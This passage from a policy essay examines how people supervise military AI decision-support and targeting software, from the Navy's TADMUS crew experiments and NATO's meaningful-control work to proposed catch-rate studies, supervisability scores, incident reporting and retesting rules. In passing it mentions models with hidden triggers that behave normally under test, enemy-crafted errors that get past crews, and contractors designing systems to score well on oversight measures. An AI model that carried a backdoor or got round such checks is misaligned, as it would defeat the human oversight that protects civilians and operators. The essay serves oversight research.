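A force can also reduce the harm from waiting by fielding the system under an interim approval that keeps a person in the loop. It could test ordinary crews during the first weeks and let the system fire on its own only if the crews reach a pass mark set beforehand. After each retraining, some of the crews would repeat the test with the new model's errors. The counter-drone memo already provides for conditional and time-limited approvals, so adding this condition would not require a new process.

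## Research programmes that have studied human supervision

For most of the 1990s, the US Navy ran the kind of crew experiments that the rules for approving weapons still don't require. It set up the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme because investigators suspected that stress had contributed to the Vincennes shootdown. The Naval Ocean Systems Center in San Diego, which built a new display, ran the programme jointly with the Naval Training Systems Center in Orlando, which concentrated on training.

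### The errors officers made with existing displays

The programme began by studying how a ship's captain and tactical action officer, who runs the fight on the captain's behalf, make decisions. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that these officers mostly relied on recognition. In 87 per cent of the exchanges about what was happening, they matched events to something they had seen before, and in 12 per cent they worked out a new explanation. Of the actions they chose, 94 per cent were familiar tactics that fitted the rules of engagement.

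Recognition is fast, but it fails if the officer misremembers what the aircraft has done. In simulator tests with existing displays, experienced teams mixed up track numbers, for example recalling 7003 as 7033. They also remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, or attributed one aircraft's past behaviour to another. Some kept their first judgment of a threat regardless of later data.

These errors closely resemble the ones proposed in competing explanations for the Vincennes shootdown. Experienced officers made them in a simulator, where nobody could die, so the Vincennes crew seems less likely to have been unusually careless.

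### Eight teams and a new display

Morrison and colleagues decided that the new display should present data the ship already had so that officers had less to remember, without filtering the data heavily or taking over decisions. One panel plotted an aircraft's height and distance over time, together with the ranges at which it could attack the ship and the ship could attack it. Another listed the planned responses, when each was due and which ones the crew had already taken. A small arrow showed whether the aircraft was climbing, level or descending, which officers using conventional displays still had to work out for themselves eight years after Vincennes.

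The software also produced its own threat assessment. A panel beside it listed the evidence for and against, the missing information, and the assumptions an officer would have to accept. For example, the officer might have to assume that an aircraft was armed to treat it as a threat, and could send a friendly aircraft to check.

The main experiment used eight expert Navy teams in a simulated combat information centre. Each team worked through four crowded and ambiguous peacekeeping scenarios, two with the new display added to the existing one and two without it. The researchers varied the order, so practice alone should not explain the results.

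| What the researchers measured | Effect of adding the display |
|---|---|
| Critical aircraft and ships the team identified early and midway through a scenario | More |
| Critical aircraft and ships identified late | No clear difference |
| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | More likely |
| Warnings sent, and aircraft lit up with radar as a threat | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Fewer |
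| Share of talk devoted to the critical aircraft and ships | No significant difference |

Recognising a threat earlier leaves more ways to respond. The officers also used the display voluntarily. Observers checked once a minute and found them looking at it in 66 per cent of checks. The officers rated its usefulness 5.97 out of 7.

But the Navy had started the programme because a crew shot down an airliner, and none of these measures counts wrongful engagements. The evidence that the display would protect friendly and neutral aircraft came from officers' ratings of the panel that listed evidence for and against. Defending itself sooner makes a crew safer if the aircraft is hostile, but could make things worse if it isn't. The experiment also does not show how often crews caught the software's wrong threat assessments.

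The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The drop in exchanges of sensor data only just reached the usual threshold for significance, and the calculation seems to use 16 pairs of results from only eight teams, although results from the same team aren't independent. Eight teams would also be too few to establish a high catch rate. Even if the researchers had planted one wrong identification for each team and all eight had caught it, the true catch rate could still have been as low as 69 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

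Morrison and colleagues did not have the resources to test each panel separately. The altitude arrow may have produced most of the benefit or almost none of it, so a designer who wanted the same benefit would have to copy the whole display.

The officers disliked a panel of coloured squares that showed how well an aircraft matched a template for known threats, and did not use it as intended, so the designers removed it from the next version. This was probably the panel most like a modern AI label, which also shows how well a track fits a pattern. The officers also asked to be able to override the software's priorities and threat assessments. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly) sets out design principles from the same work, and *A Benchmark Usability Study of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Schmorrow, 1998) examines the display's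 usability.

### Adding five and a half hours of training

By the late 1990s the programme had tested displays and training separately. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, describes a plan to test them together. Eight six-person teams would use the ordinary simulator. In eight other teams, the captain and the tactical action officer would use the new display, and the whole team would receive the training. All the participants were experienced officers studying at the Navy's Surface Warfare Officers School, with at least 48 hours on the simulator.

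Running every training method the programme had developed would have taken about twelve and a half hours, so the researchers cut the course to five and a half. The students spent two and a half hours at a computer learning to make decisions from conflicting evidence, half an hour on teamwork, and then two and a half hours practising in scenarios and reviewing their own mistakes. Although the programme was named for stress, the researchers gave priority to decision-making and teamwork over stress management.

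The display was also a teaching aid. After a practice scenario, the team could replay it, stop where it became difficult, and plan what to do the next time. For example, the rules might not let the ship warn an aircraft until it had left its own country's airspace, even though the aircraft was already close enough to attack. Inexperienced students often mishandled such cases.

Comparing teams that had both the display and the training with teams that had neither could show whether the combination worked, but not whether the display or the training was responsible. Five teams had used the display without the training in 1998, which would help to separate the two effects, but the researchers ran those sessions partly to refine their procedure. By June 1999, after about nine years of TADMUS, four teams had completed the final experiment.

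Scoring was a less obvious problem. Expert raters used an index of whether and when a team took each expected action, and Johnston and colleagues call getting adequate agreement between raters a major challenge. For example, if a team announced that it planned to warn an aircraft but reported the warning only later, one rater might credit the plan while another waited for the report. The researchers therefore scored planning and execution separately, agreed on detailed criteria and wrote a handbook for the raters.

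This was sensible, but it changed the measuring instrument. The 1996 experiment had used its own modified form of the same index, so scores from 1996 and 1999 may not be comparable, even though both measure how a team handles an approaching aircraft.

### What reached the ships

The training came into wider use than the display. The teamwork module, Team Dimensional Training, became part of a separate programme that supported instructors aboard ships. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris describe another product, the TADMUS Integrated Trainer, which let sailors study tactical decisions at their own pace. Budget cuts, smaller crews and more time overseas had increased the demand for training that crews could do on board.

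In 1999 the display was still a standalone machine. It ran in time with the simulator but exchanged no data with it, and role players had to smooth over discrepancies between the two. It is unclear how much of the display survives in any shipboard system. A ship can adopt a better debriefing method with a booklet and a trained instructor, but a new display has to fit into the combat system. That involves the same contracts and slow development that Ding blames for the original fault.

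Even the training's effects were not guaranteed to last. TADMUS scored four kinds of teamwork, including supporting behaviour and information exchange. When the Navy investigated the Gettysburg shootdown a quarter-century later, it blamed a lack of "forceful backup" and too little training as a group. The Navy had known for years how to teach and score very similar skills, but crews benefit only if they have time to practise them.

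### NATO's six dimensions of control

TADMUS studied one job on one kind of ship, whereas the NATO research group HFM-330 studied how people can keep meaningful control of any kind of military AI. An earlier NATO team had named six dimensions of control, and HFM-330 worked for four years on putting meaningful control into practice.

Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, give the group's working definition. People have control if they can make informed choices in time to influence an AI system, either to bring about an effect they want or to prevent one they don't. The six dimensions are matters of degree. Cases from the record of supervised weapons show how each can fail:

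| Dimension | A case in which it was weak or missing |
|---|---|
| Freedom to choose among the possible actions | An officer who sees only the few plans that the software ranked highest |
| Ability to change what the system does | A Ukrainian drone operator whose radio link fails after the target is selected |
| Time to decide and act | The Patriot crew that had about a minute before shooting down the Tornado |
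| Understanding of the situation | The Vincennes crew, which believed a climbing airliner was descending |
| Understanding of the system | The Gettysburg crew, which did not know its friend-or-foe equipment had failed |
| Ability to predict the system | The Patriot director whose order to get ready launched a missile |

The list covers these accidents well, which is a reason to take it seriously. An average score across its dimensions would probably be misleading, because the Patriot director's crews had a picture of the sky and some freedom to choose, yet a single wrong prediction still killed a pilot. The dimensions, like the Pentagon's 13 concepts, also have no pass marks.

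Boardman and McNeish, of Britain's defence science laboratory, also doubt that someone watching in real time can always provide control. The enemy may cut communications, the system may have to react too fast, there may be too many machines, or the information may be too complex for anyone to follow. Control then has to come from decisions made beforehand, such as limits on where, when and how the system may operate. Planners would have to foresee legal and moral problems, which is difficult in a war.

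The group's final report, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, is dated December 2025, and NATO released it on January 14, 2026. It distinguishes real-time control from control in advance, control by one person from control shared among several, and direct from indirect control. It covers older planning software, deep learning and generative AI, and one of its scenarios involves an armed ground robot underground.

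According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, the NATO report offers 17 possible methods for keeping control, including technical design, measures of situation awareness and training for organisations. A "holistic bowtie model" links the person and the machine to their organisation, society, and Earth and space. Nordic Defence Sector reports that the group saw no universal solution and hoped further research would build on its methods.

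After four years, the group had a shared definition and a catalogue of methods to try. These are useful to a designer who might overlook that an operator needs to predict the machine as well as understand it. But a certifying official needs evidence of how much a given method raises the catch rate, which would have to come from experiments on each method. The model as a whole is hard to test because its scope ranges from a single console to the entire planet.

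### American research agendas, triage and ethics

The National Academies' 2021 report on human-AI teaming was also mainly a research plan. It seems to have influenced testing slowly, since the Pentagon's 2025 test guidebook still described the assessment of such teams as incomplete. The plan may have prompted good studies, but by 2025 it had not led to a settled method.

DARPA has studied narrower questions. Its In the Moment programme concerns trust in AI decisions about triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, cite it as an example of a narrow decision-support system. They argue that a narrow system is easier to test and that people are less likely to use it for untested tasks. But they worry that users will go beyond what developers have tested with language-model assistants that find enemy units,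 analyse intelligence, draft plans and send orders to drones.

Unlike identifying an airliner, triage can lack an agreed right answer, because two experienced medics can have good reasons to disagree about which casualty should come first. In such cases, researchers can measure whether people are willing to delegate the decision, but can't calculate a catch rate. Results on trust in triage would therefore be more relevant to a commander weighing risks to civilians than to the watch officer.

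ASIMOV, another DARPA programme, aims to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is for an autonomous system. A reliable measure could help a force decide which cases a machine may handle and which need a person. But the measure would probably miss some of the worst errors. Software that labels a clinic as a command post with high confidence may also rate the strike as ethically easy, because the strike is difficult only if the building is recognised as a clinic. The measure would work best on cases that are hard for reasons the software can detect, such as visible civilians near a tank.

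IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, has tried using software to check people, rather than people to check software. Its REASON programme is meant to evaluate and challenge intelligence analysts' conclusions. Some staff seem to have expected this kind of check from Maven before the Minab strike, and a tool built to challenge analysts could provide it.

### China's requests for software

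Work outside the United States and its allies is harder to judge. Probasco and colleagues cite one request from China's People's Liberation Army for a battalion and company "command decision-making model and human-machine teaming software". They also describe a Chinese company, StarSee, that markets a "Real-time Combat Intelligence Guidance System" to combine intelligence for commanders.

These show demand for teaming software, but they are not findings about supervision. An army may want the software to help officers catch the machine's errors, or to have them decide faster and interfere less. If Chinese researchers have tested trained battalion staffs on software with planted errors, their results could be as useful as those from TADMUS, because the limits of attention and memory are the same in any army.

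### Why the results have not added up

TADMUS has the clearest record of experiments with trained crews. DARPA's OFFSET study covered only two swarm commanders. The Air Force's DASH trials used working battle managers and software much closer to what forces now buy, but did not measure how often officers rejected bad plans.

The TADMUS results could build on one another because the researchers kept studying the same job. According to Schweitzer Online, a bookseller's page for the volume that collects the programme's lessons, the research shared an operational problem, theory, method and task. Officers complained about a panel in one experiment, and the designers removed it before the next. The trainers could use the display from one half of the programme to teach the lessons of the other half. The programme still left gaps after nine years of work on a single job, which suggests that short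 projects spread across many jobs will leave larger ones.

Research on meaningful human control has no shared task. van Diggelen, Burken and Vince (2025), in *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems*, note that it draws on philosophy, law, military doctrine, psychology and AI, and that these fields need common concepts to understand one another. Boardman and McNeish list human participation, involvement, supervision, validation, judgment and agency among the terms in use, each with its own qualifiers. For example, a lawyer may find that a system allows "appropriate judgment" while a psychologist finds that its operators have poor "situation awareness". Both may be right, but they cannot combine their findings without shared concepts.

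van Diggelen, who chairs several NATO groups on the subject, has proposed with colleagues a set of methods for analysing, designing and evaluating human control. Something like it is probably necessary. But agreement on words won't by itself produce agreement on scores, since the TADMUS raters had a common index and still scored the same teams differently.

Military AI has also changed more than the research on supervising it. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, write that more capable and interactive AI has challenged the old picture of a person supervising a high-performing machine at a well-defined task. TADMUS fits that old picture. Its designers deliberately left the data mostly unprocessed, whereas Maven and Gospel are valuable because they sift data that nobody could read in full. The finding that officers confuse track numbers under pressure should hold for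 any system that uses track numbers, but the finding that a better display led to earlier recognition of threats is less certain to hold when software has already selected what the display shows.

Time is another obstacle. Nine years into the TADMUS programme, four teams had completed its last experiment, and an AI supplier may replace its model many times in that period. A NATO symposium on human control in information warfare warned of human factors becoming "the first victim of speed (again)" and called for robust ways to evaluate control. TADMUS suggests that developing them could take years, even if researchers study only one task and have experienced officers to test.

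## Research that could start now

Laboratories could build on each other's supervision experiments faster if they shared a task, a set of planted errors and a way of scoring, as the TADMUS researchers did. Two recent sets of recommendations already contain many of the ideas for such work.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, want the Pentagon to make a specific person accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target. They also want it to pay for research on reliability and security, write purchasing standards, and teach operators and commanders how the software fails. They want testing to get more money now, before a Pentagon team finishes the standard assessment method that Congress ordered in the defence act for 2026.

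The other is the AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit from the University of Southern Denmark. The project consulted 49 people from different fields through surveys, interviews and workshops. It collected 54 sets of practices covering a system's life from the first plans to retirement. The practices reflect experts' opinions, and the toolkit doesn't estimate how much any of them would raise the catch rate.

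Neither document describes an experiment in enough detail to run it, but a laboratory could turn the advice in both, along with other proposals from 2025 and 2026, into five research programmes.

### Trained crews in shared simulators

The most basic question is which displays, deadlines and error rates help trained crews catch more of the software's mistakes. Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest stress-testing the software in simulated "military ranges" and measuring how faithfully it follows its operators' intent, including under time pressure and when a crisis could escalate. The same ranges could also test supervision if trained crews sat at the consoles and researchers planted errors among the software's recommendations.

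The US Air Force already has a suitable place for this research, the battle laboratory in Las Vegas where it holds its DASH trials of battle-management software. AFCEA reports that human-performance specialists from the Air Force Research Laboratory took part in three events in 2025, and that the Air Force planned three more for 2026. British and Canadian operators have also taken part, according to Nellis Air Force Base. The organisers could mix a few faulty plans in with the good ones and record which plans the officers reject and when.

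Charles River Analytics' *Developing a testbed for evaluating human-AI collaboration to enable safer, smarter interactions* describes a further $1.7 million contract from the Air Force Research Laboratory, for a testbed to compare interface designs for people who work with AI. The lasting product of this programme would be a shared library of scenarios, planted errors and scoring rules, so that catch rates measured in Las Vegas and Britain can be compared.

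The main obstacle is finding crews who haven't helped to build the software, as the measurements would require. At the May 2026 event, operators gave developers immediate feedback, according to DefenseScoop. That is a good way to improve software, but it would make those operators unsuitable for the measurements.

### An experiment with 84 operators

Suppose researchers want to know whether a new display raises the catch rate from 60 to 75 per cent. One group of operators sees only the software's label and confidence score. The other also sees whether the aircraft is climbing and whether the friend-or-foe system is working.

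The researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement of this size if it is real (80 per cent power), and at most a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference if there is none. If p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates, the number of independent planted errors that each group needs is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. With catch rates of 0.60 and 0.75, each group needs about 150 errors.

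One operator's results on several errors aren't independent, so the study needs more errors in total. If each operator sees five errors and the correlation between one operator's results is 0.1, the number of errors needed per group rises by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4, from 150 to 210, which requires 42 operators. If 2 per cent of recommendations are wrong, each operator has to judge 250 to see five errors, which takes a little over four hours at one a minute.

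| Planted errors per operator | Operators per group | Recommendations each | Time each, at one a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 50 | 50 minutes |
| 5 | 42 | 250 | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| 10 | 29 | 500 | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 20 | 22 | 1,000 | 16 hours 40 minutes |

Longer sessions reduce the number of operators needed, though each added increase in length helps less, and they also test whether attention lasts. The correlation is a guess that a small pilot study should check. If it were 0.3, the design with five errors per operator would need 66 operators per group.

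The experiment would also show whether the new display makes operators refuse too many correct recommendations. The catch rate might rise to 75 per cent while refusals of correct recommendations rose from 5 to 10 per cent. Operators would then catch three more errors in every 1,000 recommendations but block 49 more correct ones, so a commander might well prefer the old display.

Researchers would need far fewer people if each operator used both displays, because differences between operators would then largely cancel out. On the same assumptions, about 27 operators would be enough, each judging 250 recommendations per display. But an operator who learns from the new display to check the altitude may keep doing so with the old one, which would hide some of the new display's benefit.

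Small improvements are much harder to detect. To distinguish 65 per cent from 60 per cent, the researchers would need about 410 operators per group, so they should test large changes first.

### A supervisability score with a pass mark

An official who approves a system would benefit from a measure of how well its operator can supervise it. Richard and colleagues identify supervisability as the largest gap in the evidence on software agents.

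Rosen and Anderson-Samways say purchasing standards should include "monitorability", for example through readable records that faithfully reflect the system's reasoning. The AutoPractices Project recommends that officials set risk thresholds before development begins and require more human intervention where the risk is higher. Neither proposes a numerical pass mark.

To find a simple measure that predicts how well crews catch a system's errors, researchers could give crews several systems that do the same job. For each system, they would record how well the crew predicts its next action, what share of checks the crew finishes before the deadline, and whether a rejection actually stops the action. They would then see which of these results best predicts the catch rates of new crews. Developers could use a measure that predicted well to identify, early on, designs that were unlikely to pass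 a full crew test.

This study needs many systems as well as many crews. A measure with no predictive value has a one-in-six chance of ranking three systems in the right order, but only a one-in-720 chance with six. Six industry teams took part in the third DASH event, according to ExecutiveGov's *US, Allies Test AI-Enabled Human-Machine Teaming in Coalition Battle Management Sprint*, so a single event might supply enough systems for a first attempt.

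The pass mark should depend on the software's error rate. Suppose an authority will accept wrong launches for at most 2 in 1,000 hostile labels, and the system has no run-time monitor. If 2 per cent of those labels are wrong, crews have to catch 90 per cent of the errors, but if 1 per cent are wrong, 80 per cent is enough. Researchers can calculate the pass mark once officials have decided how many wrong launches are acceptable.

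The main obstacle is that contractors will design systems to score well. If the score rewards predictable behaviour, a contractor could make the system more predictable without making its errors easier to notice. The AutoPractices Project warns more generally against evaluation by checklist, and says that not deploying the system should remain an option after a poor result. One safeguard would be to keep some full crew tests, with planted errors that the contractor hasn't seen.

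### Following units for months

A four-hour experiment can't show what happens to a crew that uses the software every day for half a year. ANU's *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025) warns that automation bias can make decision makers less likely to use and maintain their own expertise. The AutoPractices Project recommends that planners consider whether routine use would weaken people's skills before development begins, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways list loss of skill among the ways these systems can fail.

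Researchers could check these warnings by testing operators before their units adopt the software, and again one, three and six months later. Each time, the operators would do one session with the software and planted errors, and another without it. Some units would adopt the software six months later than others and serve as a comparison. Choosing the order by lottery should make the two groups similar.

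The session without software helps distinguish between two causes of a falling catch rate. Suppose operators begin by catching 75 per cent of the software's errors and identifying 80 per cent of aircraft correctly by hand. After six months, they catch only 60 per cent of the errors. If they still identify 80 per cent of aircraft correctly by hand, they have probably come to trust the software too much. If they now identify only 65 per cent, they have lost skill, and telling them to be more sceptical won't restore it.

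A force could use the results to decide how often crews should work a watch by hand. The study would be difficult to keep going because armed forces move people between posts. If it starts with 60 operators and 5 per cent leave each month, about 44 remain after six months, and those who stay may be unusually good or bad at the job. Engineers may also update the software during the study, so the researchers would have to record which version each operator was using.

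### Pooling failures and near misses

Researchers can plant realistic errors only if they know which errors fielded systems make. Civil aviation collects this information through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot explains in CircleID's *Safe for Whom* that reports go to NASA, which cannot punish anyone. NASA protects the reporter's identity, and someone who reports promptly gets limited immunity for an unintended violation. The regulator has accepted that it learns more this way than by penalising every mistake.

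The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary AI reporting hub based partly on this system. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would instead make reporting a legal duty where AI could threaten national security. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and discusses both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. A force could combine the two approaches by requiring reports of actual harm and leaving near misses to a protected voluntary channel, since nobody can enforce a duty to report an error that only one operator noticed.

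Armed forces already collect reports of incidents and near misses involving other equipment. CNA's *Maximizing Mishap Prevention Through Effective Near Miss Reporting* (2025) examines American systems for doing so, including those that cover bird hazards to aircraft, malfunctions in air-dropped loads, and naval cranes. Progress on AI has been slower. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon developing repository to document when AI goes wrong* (2023) reported that the Pentagon was developing a list of AI incidents but had not yet opened it to staff. In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents with protected disclosures, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), and the Senate's bill also provides for a repository.

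A useful report of a wrong recommendation would include the software version, what the screen showed, how much time the operator had, what the operator did, and how the error was discovered. The AutoPractices Project also suggests recorders like an airliner's "black box", which would capture some errors that nobody reports.

Comparing error reports with a second, independent source gives a rough estimate of how many errors went unreported. Reports alone can't provide a catch rate, because people don't report errors they never noticed. Suppose operators report 40 wrong recommendations, an independent audit of the recordings finds 50, and 20 appear in both. The audit found half of the errors operators reported. If it also found half of all errors, there were about 100, and operators reported 40 per cent of them. The true total is probably higher, because the most obvious errors are likely to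 appear in both sources.

Secrecy and fear of punishment are the main obstacles to reporting. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* notes that contractors might also hesitate to share unfinished models if they have to report vulnerabilities broadly. A voluntary channel fails if commanders ignore the protection it is meant to provide. Patriot crews who remembered that an Army board had recommended a reprimand after the 2003 shootdown would have had good reason not to report a near miss.

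### Rules for testing a changed system again

No one has established how much a system can change before its old test results become invalid. Richard and colleagues call the threshold for renewed testing a primary unresolved issue. The AutoPractices Project calls for planners to decide in advance how long a system may run before someone reviews or retests it, and for extra safeguards if the system keeps learning in use.

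Supervision can get worse after a software update even if the software's accuracy stays the same, so a fall in accuracy should not be the only reason to repeat the crew test. Suppose the old and new versions of a program each make 20 errors in 1,000 labels, but only five of the errors are the same. If crews catch 80 per cent of the familiar errors and 40 per cent of the new ones, their overall catch rate falls from 80 to 50 per cent, and ten wrong labels get through instead of four.

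Researchers could study this by retraining one program several times, running every version on the same recordings, and testing crews who had learned on the first version. They would look for a quick automatic measure, such as the share of errors that are new, that predicts how far the crews' catch rate will fall. The measure might differ between aircraft labels and strike plans.

This research would produce a short list of rules. Richard and colleagues discuss several forms these could take, including plans that authorise a limited range of changes in advance, as American regulators allow for medical devices. Another option is to freeze the parts of an agent that act and let only its memory change. They also suggest requiring new approval when an agent starts to act differently, even if nobody has updated it.

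The main obstacle is that an overly sensitive trigger would waste crews' time. If a force checks a system every week and each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, it will order two or three unnecessary tests a year, or about 130 for fifty systems.

### What researchers can do without military access

Universities can begin without secret data by using public recordings of civil air traffic, which contain plenty of ambiguous tracks, and adding invented enemy aircraft. Retired watch officers and air traffic controllers would be better participants than students, though they may not behave like a serving crew.

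| Programme | Possible with unclassified data and existing simulators | Needs military access |
|---|---|---|
| Crew experiments | Compare displays, deadlines and error rates | Serving crews, real consoles and the fielded software's own errors |
| Supervisability score | Find out which measures predict catch rates | Set and check a pass mark for a particular weapon |
| Studies over months | Develop the tests and try them in a civilian control room | Follow units before and after they receive the software |
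| Pooled reports | Design the form and the legal protection, and code published accidents | Logs, recordings and protected reports |
| Rules for new tests | Retrain open models and measure how their errors change | The update history of fielded systems |

Civilian work could therefore show which designs help and roughly by how much, but it couldn't establish that a particular battery or headquarters is safe to use.

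### Which results have to come first

Researchers can start experiments with crews before stability testing is finished. Richard and colleagues think testers have to measure a system's stability before they measure how well people can supervise it, and this is right for an agent whose behaviour keeps changing in service. But an aircraft-identification program stays the same between updates, and researchers can give every operator the same prepared set of an agent's outputs. They can then measure how people handle known errors while others study how an agent's errors change over time.

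Other dependencies are stricter. The scoring rules must be written before the months-long studies begin, or researchers may change how they measure results partway through, as happened between the TADMUS experiments. Pass marks depend on the crew experiments, since nobody should require a 90 per cent catch rate without knowing whether any design achieves it. The rules for new tests depend on both the crew results and measurements of how the software changes. Pooled reports would make the planted errors more realistic, but the first experiments can start without them, using errors that engineers find by testing the software.

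If the work is ordered by urgency instead, armed forces should start with two cheap steps, even though the research that will use them isn't ready. The first is a simple test of how well a unit identifies aircraft by hand before the software arrives, because nobody can measure that afterward. The second is a rule to keep the logs, because nobody can study recordings that a force has deleted.

### Objections to the research

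Systems may change faster than studies finish. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon's AI strategy requires the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release, and that a board can waive test requirements that aren't set by law. If a study took a year to recruit 84 operators, its results would describe a model no longer in use.

This is a good argument against starting a new study for every model, but a weaker one against research on people, whose memory and attention don't change with each release. A standing panel of crews with prepared scenarios could also work quickly. The 84 operators need about 350 console hours in total, which ten consoles could provide in 35 hours. But a panel doesn't help if officials field the model before reading the results.

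Enemies also adapt. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list threats such as false sensor data, corrupted training data and models that behave normally in tests until a hidden trigger sets them off. Crew tests are still useful against these attacks, because an officer who checks a label against the flight schedule may catch an error whatever caused it. But an enemy will look for errors that officers miss, so the catch rate for accidental errors is probably higher than the rate under attack. Researchers could have a separate team invent errors that get past the crews, and keep some of those errors secret.

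Secrecy is a harder objection to answer. If a force publishes a catch rate of 60 per cent, its enemies learn that deceiving the software is worthwhile. It could still publish its methods and share the results with allies. The AutoPractices Project recommends that states develop benchmarks together, but says a government shouldn't rely only on an ally's test results. British and Canadian operators took part in the DASH trials, so some joint work is already possible. But outsiders would have to take the most important figures on trust unless a legislature or an independent auditor could inspect them.

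Some people oppose the research for a different reason. They want certain weapons banned, and think better supervision could make those weapons respectable. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* raises a related worry, that decision-support software marketed as more accurate could give the use of force "a new guise of protection". A high catch rate in a well-run experiment would help sell a system, even if forces then used it in quite different conditions.

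The best reply is that forces already use these systems and describe them as supervised, and a measured catch rate could show that description to be false. This only works if researchers publish the pass mark beforehand and report failures as well as successes, and if officials are willing to withdraw a system that fails. None of this will persuade someone who thinks software should never help choose whom to kill, because that objection doesn't depend on how many errors the operator catches.
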